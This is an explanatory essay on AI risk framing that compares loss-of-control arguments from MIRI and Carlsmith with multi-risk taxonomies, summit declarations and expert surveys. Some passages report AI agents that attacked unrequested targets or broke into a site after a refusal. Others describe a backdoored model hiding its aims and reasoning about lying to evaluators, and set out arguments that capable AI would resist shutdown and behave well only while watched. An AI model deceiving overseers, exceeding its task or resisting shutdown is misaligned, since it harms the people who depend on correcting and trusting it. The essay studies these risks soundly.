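The Bletchley Park summit covered a range of AI risks, though critics often remember it as being about extinction. The British hosts planned four discussions of risk, on misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of control, and AI's effects on society, including elections, bias and inequality. The declaration, which the United States and China both signed, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also mentions fairness, privacy and disinformation, but does not use the word "extinction". At Seoul, governments gave innovation and inclusivity as much prominence as safety, and sixteen companies promised to say in advance which risks from their models they would consider intolerable.

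The Paris summit broke from earlier AI summits. Work, culture and AI in the public interest were separate topics on the agenda, and safety became part of a general theme of trust. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. One of the British government's complaints was that it did not deal sufficiently with national security.

Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, along with China, Russia and more than eighty others. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains no binding commitments. The governments take note of voluntary charters, playbooks and platforms for spreading AI, retraining workers and saving energy. In a paragraph on security, they recommend voluntary measures led by industry.

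The multiple-risk framing was strongest at the first two of these four meetings, Bletchley Park and Seoul, where ministers discussed weapons, bias and loss of control together. The New Delhi declaration contains little about danger of any kind, so the meetings did not move from one danger to several. People who wanted governments to pay more attention to discrimination or job loss gained less from the change than one might expect, because the declaration treats work as a matter of training and doesn't mention discrimination.

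### One prohibition, several reasons

Outside government, the single-danger framing returned on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the two men and former Trump White House adviser Steve Bannon were among those calling for the ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* demands that nobody develop AI that can outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety presented the statement as a successor to earlier letters, including its own one-sentence statement of 2023. More than 130,000 people have signed the new statement.

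The demand concerns one future technology and would not affect any system now in use, but the reasons given for it vary. The preamble lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms and dignity, loss of control, threats to national security and possible extinction. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement, quotes signatories whose reasons differ even more. Stuart Russell mentions extinction. Bengio wants systems that cannot hurt people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, neither of which requires superintelligence.

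The signatories agree on what to stop, but much less on why. The two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific agreement and public support, reflect this difference. Even if scientists one day agreed that a superintelligence would obey its owner perfectly, most people could still end up without work or influence, and they would have to rely on the condition of public support.

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute took the opposite approach with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles in five groups: human control, concentrated power, family and childhood, liberty, and company liability. The ban on superintelligence is only one of them. Others would forbid AI monopolies, require testing of chatbots for their effect on suicidal users, give people power over their data, and allow criminal penalties for executives. Signers included Bannon and Susan Rice, a former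 national security adviser to President Barack Obama.

None of the principles mentions racial or sexual discrimination, or the energy and water that data centres use. Leaving out discrimination may have made it easier for conservatives and progressives to sign the same text. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, supported the spirit of the principles but published its own supplement because it thought work had to be central to any debate about AI.

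The Future of Life Institute (2026) also announced that it would spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, aimed at people in five states, including Iowa and Michigan, who already felt AI's effects.

### Warnings from inside the companies

In the summer of 2026, people who build AI began to warn about it in large numbers, mostly about losing control of it. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that once AI did AI research, its abilities might grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow such research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their statement does not mention jobs, propaganda, weapons or extinction.

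In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he would have been more explicit about the threat to human existence, but he thought the organizers had chosen the wording well. It let people sign without endorsing any particular view of how bad things might get. The employees won signatures in 2026 by leaving out the worst outcome, which was the only one named in the statement the Center for AI Safety had gathered signatures for in 2023.

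Individuals were blunter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry in early September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Benton described safety researchers as caught in a race in which less careful people replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

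At the start of 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out to map the various risks of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He also warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about those risks in a quasi-religious way. By 12 September his emphasis had changed, and he called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) still lists three dangers: loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. But of these, only loss of control figures in the two developments that he says changed his mind.

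One was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, where a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be a catastrophe but far short of extinction.

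Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then try to bring in China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed with him. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about misbehaviour from the weak models of the time. That may be true of research on control, but it does not address the 2023 letter's concerns about propaganda and jobs.

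### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, nearly 300 people filled a ballroom in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, another project of the Future of Life Institute. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, spoke first, and Bannon followed. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, described AI as disrupting the usual political alliances.

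Sanders had changed his emphasis over the previous year. Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells 'crazy' implications for warfare and humanity* (2025) reported that in November 2025 he was worried about robot soldiers, teenagers who rely on AI for company, and the power of a few billionaires. A little later, Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* quoted him asking how people without jobs would get an income to feed their families. At the assembly he warned that AI could surpass human intelligence and escape human control. He announced a bill with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, to ban superintelligent AI permanently, whereas the signatories of 2025 had wanted a ban that scientists and the public could lift.

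Sanders kept making his older complaint. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported his argument that profit-driven tech leaders were making the decisions, and that society shouldn't let them continue if they admitted they were losing control. On this account, nobody stops AI development because power is concentrated. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland made a similar argument in a video that Common Dreams reported. He demanded a brake on the most advanced AI because its builders feared losing control of it, and he blamed political corruption for the lack of rules. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly.

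Bannon shared the distrust of the companies but told the audience, "We're not doomers." His nationalist remedy was to expel Chinese citizens from American laboratories and restrict any exchange of chips or knowledge with China. Sanders hoped that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative columnist had already endorsed Sanders's fears about Silicon Valley's power, lost jobs and privacy, but expected to disagree with him about what to do.

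Religious leaders also attended, as did parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The event therefore brought together people worried about different dangers. A parent there and a researcher afraid of superintelligence could both applaud a call for human control but mean different things by it. Bristow and colleagues had recommended that people publicly agree with opponents where they can, because it makes stereotypes harder to maintain. Bannon and Sanders did this when describing the problem, but they showed little agreement on how to regulate AI.

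Opponents of regulation attacked the single-danger framing. Trump's "HOAX" post, the day before the assembly, was about AI taking over the world and destroying humanity, and he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, supported guardrails in principle but argued that a moratorium would let China win the race. The AI bill that the House was due to vote on that week, the Ratepayer Protection Act, addressed a smaller danger that was visible to voters. It was meant to shield households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres.

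In November, Amodei turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) discusses both misuse and loss of control, and proposes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He again rejected a halt as neither feasible nor desirable.

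## The case for loss of control as the central danger

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think only a worldwide halt would be enough. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, and Soares is its president. They want a halt because they believe that if people build superhuman AI, the default outcome is that "we lose control of it", in the words of AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Nick Bostrom worked out this argument at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky and Soares restated it for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

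### The argument in four premises

Without its supporting detail, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves, perhaps soon.
2. Developers cannot reliably specify the goals of such systems or verify what those goals are.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gain resources and to avoid shutdown.
4. A sufficiently capable system would win a conflict with humanity.

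If all four are true, whoever builds such a system will probably lose control of it for good, whatever they intended.

The case for expecting such systems starts from hardware. *The Problem*, MIRI's step-by-step statement of the argument, notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that adding computing power can be as simple as connecting more chips. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, took three days to go from no knowledge of the game to outplaying every human. MIRI's researchers see no reason for progress to stall at the level of the best human scientists. They would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still twenty years away.

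Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily work out what is right and do it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, without changing its goal to winning. Carlsmith adds that the thesis concerns only what is possible, so intelligence and good aims might still tend to go together in practice.

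Developers therefore have to give AI systems the right goals, and MIRI's researchers think nobody knows how. Engineers train a modern AI system by rewarding certain behaviour rather than writing it line by line, and nobody fully understands the network that results. Soares calls such systems "grown not crafted" in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). MIRI's main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that like sugar and fat and went on to invent junk food. Wiener had worried about a machine that grants a wish too literally. MIRI's researchers think developers cannot yet give a system a goal of their choosing at all, because training may leave it with one that has little to do with the one they intended.

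Testing might not reveal the mistake. A system that understood its position would behave well while it was weak, because misbehaviour would get it retrained or switched off. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, with the examiner watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power.

The claim about resources and shutdown does not assume that machines have feelings or a survival instinct. Stockfish, a chess program, captures pieces because this helps it win. Similarly, a system that pursues a long-term goal is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and controls more resources. Humans need land, energy, air and water that the system could use for something else, and they might also build a rival to it. Human extinction could then be a side effect, just as builders destroy weeds on a construction site without ill will.

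To argue that AI would win a conflict with humanity, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but argues that good planning can replace many experiments. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called this the strongest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but complained that they had not properly defended some of their other assumptions. Carlsmith is more cautious. He argues that a system can be better than any human without being all-powerful, and that it would need money, chips, laboratories and secrecy in a world where the defenders also have AI.

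### The premise that makes it central

The four premises describe a danger, but to rank it above others, people who hold the single-danger framing need the further premise that losing control is irreversible and removes the chance to fix anything else.

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and repairing it. According to MIRI, superintelligent AI allows only one critical try, because a fully realistic test would have to give the system a real opportunity to take over. Carlsmith argues that a system with goals of its own might try to spread and to outwit the people containing it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does neither.

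The rest of the premise is that other problems leave a society able to respond. A country with discriminatory hiring software or high unemployment can still pass laws and work on keeping AI under control. Humans who had permanently lost control could do neither. Some writers reply that smaller harms could gradually destroy a society's ability to respond, but people who see loss of control as the central danger generally expect that loss to destroy the ability to deal with smaller harms. Someone who accepts this asymmetry can put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and still rank it first. MIRI's leaders need the argument less because they think disaster is the most likely outcome.

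However, an engineered pandemic or a permanent dictatorship could be just as irreversible as loss of control. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to rank all three above dangers that can be undone, but not to rank loss of control first among them. MIRI argues that a tyrant who wanted to rule through superintelligent AI would have to control it, which nobody could do, so it makes little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first. If control turned out to be achievable, this argument would fail, and the question of who had control would become urgent.

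### Why a list of risks can mislead

A list that gives deepfakes and extinction one line each hides the difference in scale. It can also lead legislators to work through the easier items and feel that they have dealt with AI. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares grants that job loss and AI-assisted terrorism are real problems, but says they call for quite different measures from those that would stop superintelligence. For example, a law requiring labels on synthetic video could work perfectly without delaying a dangerous system at all.

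MIRI instead wants an international "off switch", under which governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced work to monitored sites and prepare to shut that work down. Soares acknowledges some overlap with other dangers. MIRI suggests that the same measures could help in a smaller emergency, such as bots spreading false information during an epidemic.

A remedy for one danger can also make another worse, which is a reason to consider the whole list of dangers. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that some risks are a reason to restrict the most capable models to governments and trusted parties, while the risk of concentrated power is a reason to spread access widely. Someone who considered only loss of control might not notice that the restrictions can concentrate power.

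### Carlsmith's calculation

*Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, by the research group AI Impacts, breaks a similar argument into parts and concludes that whether the argument succeeds is a quantitative question. Carlsmith had tried to answer that question in April 2021. He divided the argument into six claims about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six claims are true.

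| Claim about the world by 2070 | Probability if the rows above are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
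| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

No single claim in the table is very improbable, yet their combined probability is only about 5 per cent. That result is sensitive to the individual estimates. Doubling both of the 40 per cent figures would raise it to about 20 per cent, and treating the first two claims as certain would raise it to about 10. When Carlsmith entered low and high values for every claim, the results ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but the note does not give new figures for the separate claims.

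His figure covers less than "the risk from AI". It leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and those that involve no attempt to gain power. But it isn't limited to cases where one machine rules the world, which Bostrom calls a unipolar scenario. Many competing systems could together leave humans without power. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who benefit little from the fact that no single human rules them.

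### What experts and forecasters estimate

The most recent estimates come from people who already worry about the subject. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk at a summit estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 per cent and their mean was 34 per cent. The published summary of the question does not name AI as the cause.

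In autumn 2023, AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version of the question limited the period to a hundred years, and another was about humans failing to control AI. The median answer to each version was either 5 or 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

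One criticism of the AI Impacts survey, made in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is that it overstates the danger. Another is that each version of the question reached only some of the respondents. AI Impacts replies that it deliberately assigned the versions at random to see whether the wording changed the answers, and that everyone also got a related question about extremely bad outcomes. This answers the complaint about coverage, but it does not show that AI researchers are good forecasters. The version about failing to control AI drew the higher median estimate, even though control failures are only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered each version, and many were probably choosing between round numbers.

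People selected for their forecasting record gave far lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI specialist at 3 per cent. That question excluded disempowerment, and the tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared. At the other extreme, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. According to MIRI, Geoffrey Hinton has given a figure of 10 per cent within twenty years and, in April 2024, one of more than 50 per cent for the existential threat as a whole.

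A typical AI researcher in 2023 gave loss of control at least a one-in-twenty chance, so it is hard to call the worry eccentric. But estimates vary too widely, from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent, to establish that loss of control is the central danger.

### Long chains and many routes

A common objection is that the argument needs too many contested steps, so the chance that all of them hold may be small even if each is fairly likely. Yudkowsky answers this in *The multiple stage fallacy* with an example from the 2016 American election. The forecaster Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, for an overall chance of less than 2 per cent. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same method implied a 25 per cent chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets were at 74 per cent.

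Trump's success in the early stages was itself evidence that he would pass the later ones. Similarly, a world that had already let power-seeking AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be bad at monitoring and cooperation, and so more likely to fail again. People often forget to account for this kind of evidence. They may also overlook other ways of reaching the same result, or hesitate to call any step nearly certain.

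The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks the comparison fails because a candidate who survives three stages will very likely survive the rest, whereas several steps in the AI argument remain controversial even if one accepts the others. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies that people can tell themselves they are assuming the earlier steps and still not adjust their estimates enough.

Carlsmith had foreseen the problem and restated his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. The number of steps cannot explain the gap, since it is the same in both estimates. The two men disagree about how hard it is to build AI that will not seek power, and about whether people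 could contain the failures.

Soares, posting as So8res (2022), also wrote in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that most possible outcomes are ruinous and only a narrow range leads to survival. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes the related criticism that Carlsmith should have asked what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. On that framing, several things would have to go right together, and multiplying their probabilities makes safety look improbable.

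So the arithmetic can favour either side, depending on which outcome one breaks into steps. Arguing from many routes also supports some premises more than others. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), the routes are separate advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, any one of which might let AI overtake humans. These advantages make it more likely that AI could win a conflict, but they are no reason to think it would start one.

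### What current systems show

Whether AI would start such a conflict depends on its goals, and the critics' best arguments are about those goals. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by three philosophers (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), presents dangerous power-seeking as likely only under certain assumptions. One of these concerns the word "goal", which AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* suggests may cover two different things. Customers will pay for software that pursues a task competently, but the argument for loss of control depends on software that tries to control everything. A system that always maximizes some quantity might well do that, but a useful assistant need not be such a system. Some people cite theorems about ideal agents in support of the argument, but the philosopher David Thorstad disputes that support in *What power seeking theorems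 do not show*.

MIRI replies that competence at long tasks already includes the tenacity that critics want to separate from it. A system can finish a long project in an unpredictable world only if it keeps finding ways round obstacles, and a human trying to stop it is one more obstacle. If this is right, systems will become more tenacious as they get better at long tasks, and people can check whether they do.

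The Medicare breach seems to fit the prediction only in part. The agent broke into another site after meeting a refusal, but it was pursuing the task it had been given, and nothing in the published account suggests that it sought lasting power or resisted being switched off. Laboratory evidence has a similar weakness. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model hid them from its evaluators and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie so that the company would release it. This shows that a model can conceal an aim, but not that training produces such aims by accident, because the researchers planted this one.

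Good behaviour is no easier to interpret, because a safe system and a patient, dangerous one might act alike until the dangerous one could take control. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay by the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, calls the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book untestable. The founders have a business to defend, but the difficulty is real. If misbehaviour confirms the theory and good behaviour might be concealment, tests on today's models can hardly count against it.

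Researchers can still test parts of the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces Carlsmith's broad notion of strategic awareness with a narrower claim, that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and be able to tell training from real use. Evidence that a system had this knowledge would remove one reason to think it safe, but would not show what the system would do with the knowledge.

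A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a takeover would succeed, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last may matter most in practice. Carlsmith expects increasingly severe failures that people at first manage to contain, and these could lead to recalls, laws or even international bans. He notes that countries have held back from human cloning and that nuclear accidents slowed the building of reactors, but also that decades of clear warnings about climate change have not been enough.

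### Which premises divide people

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to find where optimists and pessimists begin to disagree. They used 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, from 2018 to April 2025. Two language models independently broke each speaker's argument into premises, including unstated ones that it needed, and a third combined the results. This produced 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Of the 82 about extinction, 26 were optimistic, 43 pessimistic and 13 neutral.

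The models then compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, 1,118 pairs in all, and classified 1,072 as real disagreements. In each pair, they searched for the earliest conflict that did not depend on another.

| Type of premise at the root | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 37% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 27% |
| Factual: what is the case | 19% |
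| Definitional: what a word means | 17% |
| Moral: what is good or bad | 1% |

Truong and colleagues sorted the causal conflicts by subject and repeatedly found the same division. Optimists treat AI as something people design and can therefore correct. Pessimists think its important properties emerge from a process nobody fully directs. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, told Fridman that designers can control how AI behaves and that safety will improve gradually, as it did with jet engines. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, said that controlling superintelligence is impossible. The two sides disagree much more about the second of the four premises, which concerns goals, than about whether capable AI is coming.

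The percentages are less reliable than they look. All 1,118 pairs come from 69 conclusions, so one guest's argument can count dozens of times. The guests are also prominent people chosen by one host, and about 88 per cent are men. The low figure for morality may be partly due to the method, since speakers left more than nine in ten of their moral premises unstated and the models had to supply them.

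If the study is roughly right, both sides care about human survival, and more evidence could in principle bring them closer. Truong and colleagues think experiments or simulations could directly settle only a few of the disputed questions, such as what regulation achieves. They doubt that evidence can do much to settle whether the danger lies in how people use AI or in advanced AI itself.

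## The case for several separate risks

People who see several risks think the danger lies both in how people use AI and in advanced AI itself. Their best argument is that AI's dangers have different causes, harm different people and arrive at different times, so a policy that works against one may do nothing about the others. Someone can make this argument and still believe loss of control is quite likely.

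Suppose a bank's biased software refuses a loan to a reliable customer, a terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen, and one AI company becomes so rich that no government dares to regulate it. An audit of lending software would help the customer, screening orders for synthetic DNA would hinder the terrorists, and competition law might restrain the company. Each measure would do little about the other two problems. Research on keeping AI obedient to its operators wouldn't solve any of the three, and it could make two of them worse, because an obedient model is more useful to a terrorist or a monopolist.

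*Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the worst outcomes. It argues that AI poses several credible, independent catastrophic risks that would remain even if developers aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, a group that controlled it could take over the world. Preventing this once would not be enough, because the technology, the institutions or the people in charge could change later. MIRI replies that nobody could control superintelligent AI well enough to misuse it, but this doesn't apply to weaker systems, which people can already direct at a target.

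The dangers also rise and fall at different times. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, sorts media reports of AI incidents into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) found that some themes made up a growing share of the coverage, while others shrank or came and went. Coverage is only a rough guide to harm, but these patterns don't suggest a single problem that is getting steadily worse.

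Regulators also have much better evidence about some dangers than others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates evidence and severity separately for each risk, and describes the effects on employment, education and social cognition as still emerging. A United Nations scientific panel has warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That problem is worse for engineered pandemics, which a health ministry must prepare for without waiting for figures, than for job losses, where a labour ministry can adjust a retraining scheme as the employment figures come in.

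### Four ways of dividing the risks

A risk taxonomy is a list that sorts AI risks by cause, type of harm or both. In 2019, analysts usually divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division covers only the last step before the harm, when someone abuses the technology or a system fails. They added structural risk as a third category.

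Their historical example is the railway. Historians still debate whether interlocking train timetables helped to start and widen the First World War by forcing governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles. The second country might then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its intentions were defensive.

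Misuse and accidents each suggest a person whose behaviour needs to change. A government can deter a malicious user or deny them access, and an engineer can build a more reliable system. But a structural risk stays about the same when any one person behaves better, so people have to change the rules together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

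One event can involve more than one of these causes. When a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that if it was oversensitive, the car would look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers would have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

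*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the worst dangers into four sources, each with its own remedies. The paper came out the month after the one-sentence extinction statement that Hendrycks organized, and it explains the "numerous pathways" that the statement left out.

| Source | Kind of cause | Example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists engineer a pandemic | Biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
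| AI race | Structural | Armies hand decisions to machines to keep up with rivals | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | A company leaks a dangerous model or lets thieves steal it | Audits, several layers of defence, better information security |
| Rogue AIs | Internal to the AI | A system deceives its overseers and seeks power | Research on how to keep AI controllable |

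Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish organizational failures from failures to control an AI system, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call both accidents. The distinction is practical, because a company with an excellent safety culture could still build a system that nobody knows how to control, and a careless company could leak a system that everyone understands well.

People can misuse AI that is far from superintelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment with an AI system that designed non-toxic molecules for use as drugs. Researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. The software did what its users wanted, so better alignment would not have helped. Turning a candidate molecule into a weapon would still take much more work.

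All four sources are about catastrophes, not ordinary discrimination. People who see several risks are therefore not always those who care most about present harms.

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned a regular review of the science. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. It covers eight risks, of which loss of control is one, and sorts them into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malfunctions as AI systems failing or operating outside their intended limits, and systemic risks as broader harms to society from widespread use. The three groups are close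 to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's three categories.

Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and also co-chairs the UN panel, whose preliminary findings cover seven domains, from the economy to child safety. He signed the extinction statement too, so a person can evidently fear extinction and still find a longer list of risks useful. But governments asked for broad reviews, so the breadth of these reports is weak evidence of how the people who wrote them would rank the dangers.

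### What 74 frameworks mention

The largest collection of such lists is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. They found 34 of the frameworks by searching the literature and following citations, and experts recommended the other 40. The first release, in August 2024, contained about 770 categories of risk, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

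Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks in two ways. The first is by cause, which covers whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether anyone intends it, and whether it arises before or after the system goes into use. The second is by type of hazard or harm, with seven domains divided into 24 subdomains.

The frameworks attribute 42 per cent of the risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to human decisions, and they present 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional. With causes this evenly divided, one kind of remedy may not be enough. These figures describe how people write about AI, not how often each kind of harm occurs.

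A full breakdown by domain is available for an earlier version, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which covered 65 frameworks by April 2025.

| Domain | Frameworks that mention it | Subdomain they mention most often |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 76% | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs (41% each) |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 75% | Lack of capability or reliability (56%) |
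| Malicious actors and misuse | 71% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (57%) |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Unfair discrimination (63%) |
| Privacy and security | 68% | Loss of privacy (59%) |
| Human-computer interaction | 49% | Loss of human agency (33%) |
| Misinformation | 46% | False or misleading information (37%) |

The subdomain closest to loss of control is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. It appears in 48 per cent of those frameworks, less often than discrimination but more often than concentrated power. The later version covers 74 frameworks, and the two most common domains still appear in more than 75 per cent of them. Only 7 per cent mention risks from many AI systems interacting, and 3 per cent mention the welfare of AI systems.

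Five of the seven domains appear in at least two-thirds of the frameworks, which gives some support to the view that there are several risks. But popularity is weak evidence of importance, since people who write a new list usually read the old ones. The average framework mentions only eight of the 24 subdomains. The same word can also mean different things in different frameworks. For example, "privacy" might refer to a model leaking its training data in one list and to government surveillance in another.

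The way people divide risks also affects how large each one looks. Loss of control belongs to one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's three categories and is one of Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of risk. It is one of eight risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and its closest match in the Repository is one of 24 subdomains. Anyone who judged importance by share of the list would think the same danger had shrunk from a third to a twenty-fourth.

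### The Delphi study of 2026

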